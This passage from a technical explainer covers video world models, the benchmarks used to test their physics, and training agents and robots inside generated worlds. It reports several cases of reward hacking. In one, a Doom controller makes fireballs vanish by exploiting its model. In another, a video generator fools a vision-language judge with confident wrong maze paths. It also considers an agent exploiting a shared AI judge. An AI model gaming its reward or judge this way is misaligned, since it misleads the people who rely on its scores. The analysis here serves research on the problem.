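The large Oasis model could simulate placing torches, filling a window with glass panes and opening a door, but it failed at building. After the player had placed a few blocks, it generated large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to the model having learned the game's rules poorly. It probably happens because a few blocks in a row are often the start of a building in recorded play, so a finished building is a plausible continuation even though no key press produced it. In Lucid-v1, the picture became incoherent or the player's actions had no effect.

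Dreamer 4 handled boats, portals, breaking and placing blocks, and fights with monsters. It was weaker on the inventory, where some items were unclear or changed into others over time, although it generated the menus correctly and mostly moved the mouse cursor correctly.

Dreamer 4's developers chose the tasks, ran the test and judged the results. The sample is also small. Even if the 16 tasks were a random sample of what players do, a result of 14 would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 62 and 98 per cent. But the gap between 14 and 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, so Dreamer 4 was very probably the better simulator of tasks like these.

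The test also shows only that a player can succeed in the model where success is possible in Minecraft, not that the player fails where the real game would prevent success. A model that let the player build a wall without owning any planks would pass. The player was also trying to do ordinary things in ordinary ways, whereas a policy in training tries many strange actions and can learn to seek out the model's errors.

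### Generated robots

Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on SOAR, a collection of 180 hours of robot-arm video with recorded movements. SOAR includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, which is important because a model trained only on successful grasps has no examples of what happens when an object slips.

Human operators then steered the imagined arm in real time, picking up objects, flipping over a bowl, pressing a ball onto a plate, moving a towel and throwing a bowl. Hafner and colleagues describe the physics as accurate and say that the model overcomes the causal confusion of existing video models. Their evidence is a set of image sequences. They give no success rate and did not run the same movements on a real arm for comparison. The video has only five frames a second, so an object could slip and fall out of the gripper's reach in the 0.2 seconds between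 two frames.

### Tests of physical law

A model that generates a convincing falling ball may have learned how gravity accelerates things, or it may be reproducing the most similar fall in its training data. The results look alike for a familiar ball at a familiar speed but can differ when the ball or speed is unusual. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) is a controlled study of whether video models learn such rules or imitate similar cases. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites it in support of its own observation that generated video often gets contact, friction and the movement of flexible objects wrong.

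*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real experiments. Its makers filmed 66 experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, each twice from three angles. Models that start from an image receive a single frame and a description and have to generate the next five seconds.

Part of the score measures whether things happen in the right place. Software marks the area $A$ in which something moves in the real video and the area $B$ in which something moves in the generated one, and computes their overlap:

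$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels and their paths share 500 of them, the overlap is 500 out of 1,500, or 33 per cent. A second version of this measure also requires the movement to happen at the right time, and a third measure compares the pixels themselves. The final score allows for differences between the two real recordings of each experiment, because a real experiment never repeats exactly.

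The 2025 paper tested generators such as Sora, Runway and Pika, which are now old, and found their physical understanding "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism". *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) has since rewritten unclear prompts and removed false signs of movement from the reference videos. On this revised benchmark, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 per cent for its own model, the highest of 17 models in September 2026. In the same paper, training two existing generators with captions that describe the physics in each video improved their scores.

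Developers now use Physics-IQ to guide their work, so a higher score may partly reflect adaptation to its 66 experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* notes that some researchers have used the benchmark to test methods for making generated video more physically realistic, and that the makers of Sora 2 and other models cite their scores on it.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, dispense with reference videos and measure whether a generated video obeys a known law. For a ball thrown at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ that lands at its starting height, the greatest height $H$ and the distance $R$ are

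$$H=\frac{v^2\sin^2\theta}{2g},\qquad R=\frac{v^2\sin2\theta}{g},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac HR=\frac{\tan\theta}{4}$$

Without air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees over level ground rises to exactly 1/4 of its range. The launch speed and the strength of gravity $g$ cancel out of this ratio, so software can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the scene's intended scale. In other tasks, two pendulums of equal length but different weight must swing at the same rate, and a rolling wheel must move forward as far as its rotation implies.

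Gao and colleagues tested eight video generators on 40 such tasks, with four videos for each task and model. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. The score for a video is

$$S=0.15\,C+0.85\,P$$

where $C$ measures whether objects persist and move without jumps, and $P$ measures agreement with the law. If $C$ is below 80, $P$ counts as zero. A smooth video with entirely wrong physics can therefore score 15. If the best model's videos averaged between 80 and 100 for $C$, the physical part of its score was only about 50 to 54 out of 100. Some of the shortfall may come from videos in which the software could not measure the relevant quantities, since these also receive no points for physics.

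Gao and colleagues use an AI model to judge $C$ but assess the physics by measurement. They cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4 per cent of questions about the objects in a video but only 64.6 per cent of questions about the physics.

All eight models generate a clip from an image and a prompt, and they don't include Dreamer 4 or any Genie model. The results are still relevant to interactive models, because many of those start from generators of this kind. They show how often a current generator breaks simple physical laws in scenes designed to display them, but not whether these errors would make an agent fail.

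### Judging a model by the agent's success

A closed-loop benchmark has an agent use the world model and measures how often the agent completes its task. *World Model for Robot Learning* considers such tests closer to real use than comparing single clips, because the agent acts, receives a new observation and decides again.

World-in-World, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, uses a world model to plan when an agent must decide what to do. A base policy proposes several sequences of actions, the world model generates a video of each, and a second program scores the videos. The agent carries out all or the first part of the best plan, then plans again. If a world model doesn't accept movements directly, the benchmark converts them into a camera path or a sentence.

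The table compares the results of a base policy built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text, with the best results from any world model added to it. All the tasks run in conventional simulators. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for the questions, where they are answer scores.

| Task | Attempts | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 551 | 50.3 | 64.8 |
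| Finding the place shown in a picture | 144 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Answering questions about a building | 184 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 200 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The gain on recognition is solid. The gain on navigation is probably real but less certain, because it rests on only 144 attempts and is the best result from more than a dozen models. For the robot arm, the difference of two percentage points amounts to four attempts out of 200, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view. With a weaker base policy, however, a world model raised the arm's success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent. So the benefit depends on both the model's accuracy and how much room the policy leaves for improvement.

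The accuracy of a model's generated views predicted the agent's success better than their visual appeal did. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the generated views with those that the agent's movements really produced, which checks the consequence of a particular action. They measured appeal with two networks trained to predict human preferences, and models with high scores often helped the agent no more than others.

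Zhang and colleagues conclude that control matters more than visual quality. Their strongest evidence is that further training on movements and the resulting views raised the Wan2.1 generator's scores from 58.3 to 62.6 per cent on recognition and from 38.2 to 45.1 per cent on navigation. But this training also taught the model what the simulator's buildings look like, so better control may explain only part of the gain. In addition, the best recognition result came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that received only text and had no such training.

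The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites these results as a reason to doubt that a better FVD means a better simulator. The doubt is reasonable, although World-in-World's comparison rated the appeal and sharpness of single images and did not use FVD. The survey also describes RoboWM-Bench, which extracts a robot's actions from a generated video and then executes them to check whether the robot could do what the video showed.

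*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on tasks for a two-armed robot and averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of robot policies trained on the generated data, and only 0.360 with success at planning.

These figures suggest that people's impressions of a video are a poor guide to how useful it is for planning, but they are too uncertain to prove it. Shang and colleagues ran the planning test on only six models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. That range includes the correlation with human ratings.

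Google's video generator Veo 3.1 received the highest score, 0.79, from an AI judge of how realistically the robot handled objects, and human raters placed it near the top for physics. But it scored only 0.12 for how closely the arm followed the recorded path. CtrlWorld, a smaller model built for robots, scored 0.62 for handling objects and 0.48 for following the path. CtrlWorld received the robot's movements, while Veo received only an image and an instruction, which didn't specify the exact path, so the comparison doesn't show that Veo is worse at physics. It does show that people and an AI judge can rate a video highly even when the arm moves quite differently from the real one.

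To test whether a model follows instructions about actions, the benchmark gives it three different instructions for the same scene and measures how much the three videos differ. A model could therefore score well by getting all three instructions wrong in different ways, for example by knocking over a cup it was told to pick up.

In the planning test, the world model generated a video of the task and a second network converted it into movements. The best of the six models, WoW, completed 20 per cent of attempts at adjusting a bottle and 21 per cent at pressing a bell. TesserAct completed 1 and 35 per cent respectively. An ordinary robot policy, trained on real demonstrations from the simulator, completed 77 and 66 per cent. The second network may have caused some of the failures. Shang and colleagues also describe planning from the first image and don't mention replanning during the task,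 so small errors may have gone uncorrected.

### What has to be right for a given task

Whether a generated world is accurate enough depends on the task, so no single score can establish it. A practical standard is to list the facts that determine success at the task and test whether the generated world reproduces them.

| | Navigation | Grasping | Long crafting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be right | distances, angles, walls and openings, and landmarks on return | the gripper's position, contact, friction, weight and slipping | item counts, recipes, the effects of each tool, and what the player has already built |
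| Can be wrong | fabric, wood grain, small objects off the route | the far side of the room | clouds, the shapes of distant hills |
| A suitable test | walk in a loop and compare the last view with the first | send the same movements to the model and a real arm | compare the inventory with the game's record after each step |

In navigation, small errors in movement matter more than they appear to on screen. In World-in-World, one turn is 22.5 degrees. If a model turned the view by 21.5 degrees instead, hardly anyone would notice, but after 16 turns, which should make a full circle, the agent would face 16 degrees away from where it should. A robot grasping a cup may need no more than two seconds of accurate prediction, but an error of a few millimetres in that time can make its fingers miss the handle.

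A crafting sequence depends much less on detailed pictures and precise movement, but the chance of an error grows with each step. If a model simulated each of Dreamer 4's 25 instructions correctly 98 per cent of the time, it would complete the whole sequence without an error only 60 per cent of the time.

How closely a generated world must match the real one also depends on how long the model has to run without correction. Dreamer 4's imagined inventory is unreliable, yet imagination training improved the policy most at smelting and crafting. The imagined rollouts are short, so the model never has to track an inventory for 20 minutes, and Minecraft itself tracks it when the finished agent plays.

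## How policies exploit errors in the model

Tests on recorded play measure a world model's average error in the situations that players usually got into. A policy in training doesn't stay in those situations. It tries many actions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with high predicted rewards more frequent. Some predictions are high because the action is good and others because the model is wrong, and training inside the model provides no way to distinguish the two.

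Merely picking the policy with the highest estimated score can turn small random errors into a large overestimate. Suppose 1,000 policies are each worth 50 points, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The errors average out to about zero, but the highest estimate will typically be about 66. The policy with that estimate is no better than the others, and its score is overestimated by about 16 points.

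A world model's errors tend to be largest where its training recordings contain few examples. If no recorded player walked off a high cliff, the model may generate a soft landing at the bottom, and a policy trained to reach the valley quickly will learn to jump off the cliff.

*Model exploitation* is the learning of behaviour that scores well only because the world model or the reward model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines when a world model leaves room for it. There must be two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order:

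$$\hat J(\pi_1)>\hat J(\pi_2)\quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_1)<J(\pi_2)$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward in the real environment and $\hat J$ is its expected total reward in the model. The paper proves that such pairs are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. But the definition counts even a tiny error in ranking two policies that training may never reach. The proof shows that exploits exist, but not whether an agent will find them or how much reward it would lose.

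### The Doom agent that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018 when they trained a controller with only 1,088 weights to play Take Cover inside a recurrent network. They had trained the network on 10,000 recorded episodes of random play to predict the next latent and whether the player would die. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 steps.

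In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent made it vanish by moving in a certain way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that fireballs cannot be extinguished like this in the real game, so the skill was useless there.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the model. The network only approximated the game and did not keep the number of monsters right. The controller also received the network's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. It could therefore learn movements that steered the hidden state toward values from which the network would generate no fireballs. Dreamer 4's policy could exploit its model in a similar way, because it receives the internal features of the transformer that generates its world.

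Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The network predicts the next latent as a mixture of several possible outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how often the less likely outcomes occur. In the usual method, an outcome with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

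If a monster has a 10 per cent chance of firing, a temperature of 1.15 raises that to 13 per cent, while 0.5 lowers it to about 1 per cent and 0.1 lowers it to about 3 in 10 billion.

The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between episodes. Each real score comes from 100 episodes.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
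| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have survived to the end, so the near-perfect score in the imagined environment did not require a clever exploit. The agent had no fireballs to learn from in training, and it did no better than random play in the actual game.

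At a temperature of 1.15, fireballs were frequent and their paths hard to predict. A trick that needs an exact sequence of latents fails when the next latent varies from run to run, but dodging still works. The agent scored higher in the real game than in the model because the real game was easier. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less, though its scores also varied less.

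Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a setting to tune, but the table shows that tuning it requires access to the real game, which an agent limited to offline data doesn't have. Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best value. Added randomness also can't correct a consistent mistake, such as a wall that the model always leaves out.

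### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a model's estimate of a policy can be. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Its versions differ in their constants. The one below assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the model predicts rewards perfectly, and that the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*. This last assumption means one could run the model and the real environment side by side from the same state and get the same next state except with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

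For a fixed policy, let $V$ be the expected discounted reward from each state in the real environment and $\hat V$ the model's version. If $P$ and $\hat P$ stand for averaging over the next state, then

$$V=r+\gamma PV,\qquad \hat V=r+\gamma\hat P\hat V$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat V-V=\gamma\hat P(\hat V-V)+\gamma(\hat P-P)V$$

The part with $\hat V-V$ on the right is the error inherited from the next state, reduced by $\gamma$. The rest is the new error from this step. Since no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the new error is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest error in any state, it follows that

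$$\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With an effective horizon of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, this is roughly $\varepsilon H^2$. The horizon is squared because a longer one allows more model errors and leaves more reward to lose after each error.

Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of 333 steps. With a per-step error of 0.3 per cent, the bound is 332. Every policy's value lies between 0 and 333, so the bound rules out almost nothing. It becomes vacuous at $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or 0.301 per cent.

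This common form of the lemma counts some losses more than once. After the imagined and real rollouts have separated, another error cannot take away reward that the bound has already written off. Counting only the first separation gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}$$

which is 166 at the same 0.3 per cent, or half the maximum. That is better but still weak. For video, the trouble starts even earlier, because total variation treats every difference as a complete failure. A model that always made the sky a slightly wrong blue would never produce exactly the right frame, so its $\varepsilon$ could be close to 1.

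The lemma shows only that a low per-step error cannot by itself guarantee that training in imagination will improve a policy in the real environment, not that such training fails. It assumes that every error does the greatest possible damage, but some errors, such as the wrong shade of blue, do the agent no harm. Errors can also cancel out, and training only needs the model to rank policies correctly. If the model overestimates every policy's score by 50 points, the best policy still ranks first. Training in imagination did improve Dreamer 4's policy in the real game, although no one has shown that its model meets the 0.3 per cent standard.

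### Wrong worlds and wrong rewards

An imagined rollout can mislead a policy in two ways. The model may generate something that wouldn't happen, such as a log from an axe that missed the tree, or the reward model may score a correct picture wrongly. Timor and colleagues separate these errors in a bound for worlds without randomness:

$$|J-\hat J|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

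Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest error in a predicted reward, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one, so predicting a slightly wrong shade of blue counts as only a small error. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the dynamics, reward and policy can change with small changes in their inputs.

Reward errors only add up over the horizon. Dynamics errors can also grow, because the policy reacts to a wrong state with a different action, which leads to a state further off. For example, with $L_f=0.8$, $L_r=1$, $L_\pi=0.1$ and Dreamer 4's discount, a unit of dynamics error counts about nine times as much as a unit of reward error.

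The bound holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, which roughly means that small differences between two rollouts must shrink over time. This condition often fails in Minecraft, because a few centimetres can determine whether a player stays on a ledge or falls into lava. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

The bound held in all 525 small artificial problems used to test it. In the typical case it was about 29 times the real gap in one family of problems and 286 times in the other. But in the least favourable problems the real gap was more than 99.9 per cent of the bound, so something very close to the worst case can happen.

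In another experiment, reward error fell much faster with more data than dynamics error did. The fitted curves were proportional to $N^{-0.96}$ for rewards and $N^{-0.11}$ for dynamics, where $N$ is the number of training examples. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice the original amount of data, while halving the dynamics error takes more than 500 times the original amount. This result comes from one environment made of randomly initialised networks, so it is limited evidence that the world model is the bottleneck. In 30 of the paper's other test problems, both errors fell at nearly the same rate, close to $N^{-1}$.

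Timor and colleagues also distinguish noise in the rewards from bias. They study REINFORCE, a basic method that changes the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed. If reward errors are independent and average zero, the method still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the scatter. With a systematic bias, the expected squared error of the estimated direction $\tilde g$ is

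$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g-g\|^2=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\tilde g^{(1)}\big]+\|\nabla B\|^2$$

where $g$ is the correct direction, $K$ the number of rollouts, $\tilde g^{(1)}$ the estimate from a single rollout, and $B$ the total bias that the policy can expect to collect. More rollouts shrink only the variance. The bias remains unless it is the same for every policy.

A learned reward model's errors are probably more often bias than noise, because the model gives the same picture the same wrong score every time. The result about noise also doesn't apply directly to Dreamer 4, because Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage, which noise can flip.

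Two papers report reward models that gave high scores to videos of failed tasks, though in both the network being trained was the video generator, not a policy. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a vision-language model scored generated videos on whether they solved a maze. The generator learned to show a figure moving smoothly and confidently along a wrong path, and the model gave these videos high scores. *Wan-R1* also added a reward for leaving the maze unchanged, because a generator could otherwise raise its score by removing walls in later frames. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found robot videos that scored well although the robot had failed its task. It adds a gate so that a high score for appearance can't make up for failing the task. A policy trained on such scores would have the same incentive to exploit their errors.

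### Evidence from large video models

Direct measurements of exploitation in large video world models seem to be rare. A useful measurement would compare the same policy's scores in the model and in the real environment, as in the table for Take Cover. Hafner and colleagues report how often the Dreamer 4 agent succeeded in the real game, but their main results don't compare this with its success in imagination.

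In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing the problem. They train vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one example, the world model generates a successful grasp, but the same attempt fails in reality. They warn that reinforcement learning will favour such false successes, and that the risk grows as the policy's actions depart from those in the model's training data. The example shows that false successes occur, but not how often they occur or how much a policy learns to rely on them.

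A policy trained in an inaccurate world model may learn little, rather than learn to exploit the model's errors. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained robot policies in three versions of a world model and tested them in a conventional simulator. On one set of tasks, training in the least accurate version raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 and 33.4 for the other two. If the policy had learned harmful tricks in the least accurate version, its success rate should have fallen, so it seems to have mostly failed to learn anything useful.

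Exploitation is also easy to miss when researchers measure progress in the same model that they train in, because an agent that exploits the model's errors would still score well. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), for example, plots "real-world" success curves that come from the world simulator, and uses physical robots only for its final results.

### Penalising uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, steer the policy away from states that the model may predict badly. Both train several models on the same recordings and use them to estimate the uncertainty $u$ of each prediction. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

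$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

MOReL instead ends the rollout with a low reward when the models disagree by more than a set threshold.

Choosing how much caution to use is difficult. In this invented example, the policy can copy the players, try something new that works, or exploit an error in the model.

| Action | Real value | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score at $\lambda=0$ | Score at $\lambda=0.5$ | Score at $\lambda=1$ |
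|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the players | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New and useful | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Exploit | 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the policy learns the exploit. With $\lambda=1$, it only copies the players and misses an improvement that the model had predicted correctly. The intermediate value works best, but nothing in the offline data identifies it. This is the main drawback of caution, because predictions about an action that no player tried are uncertain whether the action is a mistake or a real improvement.

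The uncertainty estimate can also fail. Networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same error, such as generating a soft landing under the cliff. Ha and Schmidhuber note that earlier models with uncertainty estimates, such as PILCO, reduced exploitation without eliminating it.

Training an ensemble also takes a lot of computation. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU processors, and an ensemble of five such models would need about five times the computation. The spread of a single model's predictions can't replace disagreement between models, because it also reflects randomness in the environment. A monster that may step left or right makes the next frame uncertain even if the model knows the odds exactly, and a penalty on that uncertainty would teach the policy to avoid monsters just because their moves are random.

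### Staying close to the players

Dreamer 4 relies instead on its penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, which is much cheaper than an ensemble.

How much such a penalty restrains a policy is easiest to calculate for an ordinary objective, which maximises the expected advantage $A$ minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{prior}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

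Suppose the cloned policy chooses one action half the time and another once in 1,000 times. For the new policy to choose them equally often, the rare action's advantage must exceed the common one's by $\beta\ln 500$, or about $6.2\,\beta$. This requirement is the same whether the rare action is really better or only appears better because of a model error. Dreamer 4 has some extra protection because it ignores the size of the advantage, so a large imagined gain has no more influence on an action than a slight one.

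The penalty applies to each action separately, so it does not keep the policy in familiar places. Walking forward is common in every recording, but a policy that walks forward for five minutes may end up far out at sea, where few players went and the model may be wrong about what comes next.

In Dreamer 4, the policy trained with this penalty improved on the cloned policy, but human players still found diamonds far more often and in less time. How much the penalty contributed is unclear, because Hafner and colleagues did not compare against an agent trained without it.

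### Shorter rollouts

Errors have less time to build up in a short rollout. If the model leaves the real course with probability 0.3 per cent at each step, a 15-step rollout has a 96 per cent chance of staying on it, and a 333-step rollout only 37 per cent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon within which a policy can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. Timor and colleagues mention model-based policy optimization (2019), an influential earlier method that used short rollouts from an ensemble of models.

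The video world model of Jiang and colleagues also did worse on longer rollouts. Its FVD was 39 on rollouts of 128 frames, 50 on 256 frames and 68 on 512.

With short rollouts, the value head has to estimate all reward after the last step. If it overestimates some state, the policy will learn to end its rollouts there, exploiting an error in the value head rather than in the world model. In offline training, no real outcome corrects the estimate. Short rollouts also keep practice close to recorded situations, which makes them safer but prevents the agent from rehearsing a long plan that no player carried out.

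Jiang and colleagues choose the starting points more deliberately. They begin many rollouts just before a decisive moment, such as a grasp, and especially near states where the current policy has failed. In their example, a rollout from the beginning of the task drifts and wrongly shows the policy succeeding, while one that starts near the grasp correctly shows it failing. However, finding the states where the policy fails requires running it outside the model first.

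### New experience from the real environment

The most direct remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment and train the model on what happens, as Dreamer 3 does. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this cycle for harder tasks, where random play never reaches most of the environment, but a single round was enough for Take Cover.

Jiang and colleagues train their world model on 1,500 episodes from the original robot policy, improve the policy in imagination, record 1,000 episodes with the improved policy, and train the model once more. *HaWMPO* (2026), which presents a related method, reports that updating the model along with the policy reduces the distorted rewards that arise as the policy changes.

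The tests used LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a conventional simulator, and every method had 2,500 episodes from it. WoVR raised the average success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. WMPO, which also trains in imagination but never refreshes its model, reached 50.9 per cent, and reinforcement learning directly in the simulator reached 44.6. On the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent, while WMPO brought no improvement. WoVR also has a better video model and different starting points, so this comparison doesn't show how much the refresh contributed.

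Collecting new recordings means that training is no longer offline, which matters much more for a real robot than in a simulator. The new recordings also cover only what the current policy does. When the policy changes again, it may find errors in the model that none of the recordings can correct.

A team could look for such errors on purpose. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that the new data fills the gaps. *PROWL* (2026) does something similar with a policy that is penalized for straying from VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent. When the penalty was weak, the policy collected the reward easily by swinging the camera about twice as fast as in the stable runs. The resulting frames were hard to predict, but training on them used up the model's capacity without helping it simulate the game better. A stronger penalty stopped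 the camera-swinging but also kept the search for errors closer to what VPT already does.

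## Training game agents and robots in generated worlds

A trained agent can act in a generated world without learning, or it can continue training there. If it trains there, its scores in that world may rise because it has learned something useful or merely to exploit the model's errors. Researchers have to test the agent outside that world to find out which. Dreamer 4 passed such a test in Minecraft, and some robot policies have passed one on physical arms. DeepMind's experiments with its SIMA agents stay inside generated worlds.

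### SIMA and SIMA 2 in Genie 3

In August 2025, DeepMind tested SIMA's compatibility with Genie 3 by giving the agent navigation goals that it withheld from the world model, as Jackson reports in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* (2025). The test showed that an agent's commands can steer the model and that a scene can last long enough for the agent to reach a target. DeepMind did not report training SIMA in these worlds.

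*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced a new agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the faster and less capable Gemini models. The agent receives the screen image and returns key presses and mouse movements. It learned from recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning, in seven commercial games and three research environments.

The team first placed the finished agent in photorealistic urban and natural worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 found its way to landmarks in a wide range of them, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The evidence is a set of examples without success rates. It also shows skills from ordinary games transferring to generated worlds, while transfer in the opposite direction is what matters for training.

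The team then trained SIMA 2 with a method it calls self-improvement. One Gemini model proposes tasks that the agent could achieve from its current position. SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on finishing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, and 50 points count as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The team had adjusted the scoring model's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts.

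The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, and by the end it passed all of them. In a second experiment, Gemini chose the practice tasks. A person then guided the trained agent through the game, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour.

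The team divided the Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop or walking to a red mushroom. Gemini scored the attempts. The paper doesn't specify who wrote the tasks. Gemini can invent tasks in the full method, but the team compares scores on the same tasks before and after training, which suggests a fixed list like the first list used in ASKA.

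After training, SIMA 2 scored higher on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the tasks in natural worlds, where it had not practised, so it had not just memorised particular streets.

But the same Gemini judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, and Genie 3 generated both the practice worlds and the test worlds. If SIMA 2 had learned to exploit a weakness in either model, the exploit could have worked in the natural worlds too. The ASKA results make it less likely that such exploits explain all the gains, because a shelter in a real game is hard to fake. But they don't show that practice in Genie 3 helps outside Genie 3. Returning the Genie-trained agent to ASKA or Minecraft could have tested this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The SIMA Team describes the experiment as a preliminary example.

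### Robot policies that practise in video

Robot studies come closer to a full test because the trained policy must eventually move a real arm. In *World-VLA-Loop*, a team at the National University of Singapore trained a policy called OpenVLA-OFT to place a cup on a plate and to push a cube into a dustpan. The policy had first learned each task by behaviour cloning from about 50 successful demonstrations.

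The team built its world model from Cosmos-Predict 2, an existing video model. Such models often show a gripper grasping an object it should have narrowly missed. To correct this, the team trained the model on 35,000 recordings from a conventional robot simulator, including many failures. It then added roughly 50 successful and 50 failed attempts at each real task. Many of the failures were near misses, with the gripper slightly out of place.

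A small additional network predicts from the video model's latents whether the task has succeeded. The two train together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}+\lambda\sum_{t}(\hat r_t-r_t)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the flow-matching loss for the video, $r_t$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $\hat r_t$ is the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward term. The second term also helps the video model, because it has to represent the small differences that separate a grasp from a miss.

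During reinforcement learning, only the first frame of an attempt comes from a recording. The policy chooses 24 movements, the world model generates the frames that follow, and this exchange repeats until the attempt ends. The policy makes eight attempts at a time, and the training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

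If two of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from them.

After one round of this training, the team ran the improved policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the world model's data and repeated the process. The table shows how many of 30 attempts on the real robot succeeded.

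| Task | After behaviour cloning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup onto plate | 4 (13.3%) | 11 (36.7%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| Cube into dustpan | 8 (26.7%) | 12 (40.0%) | 16 (53.3%) |

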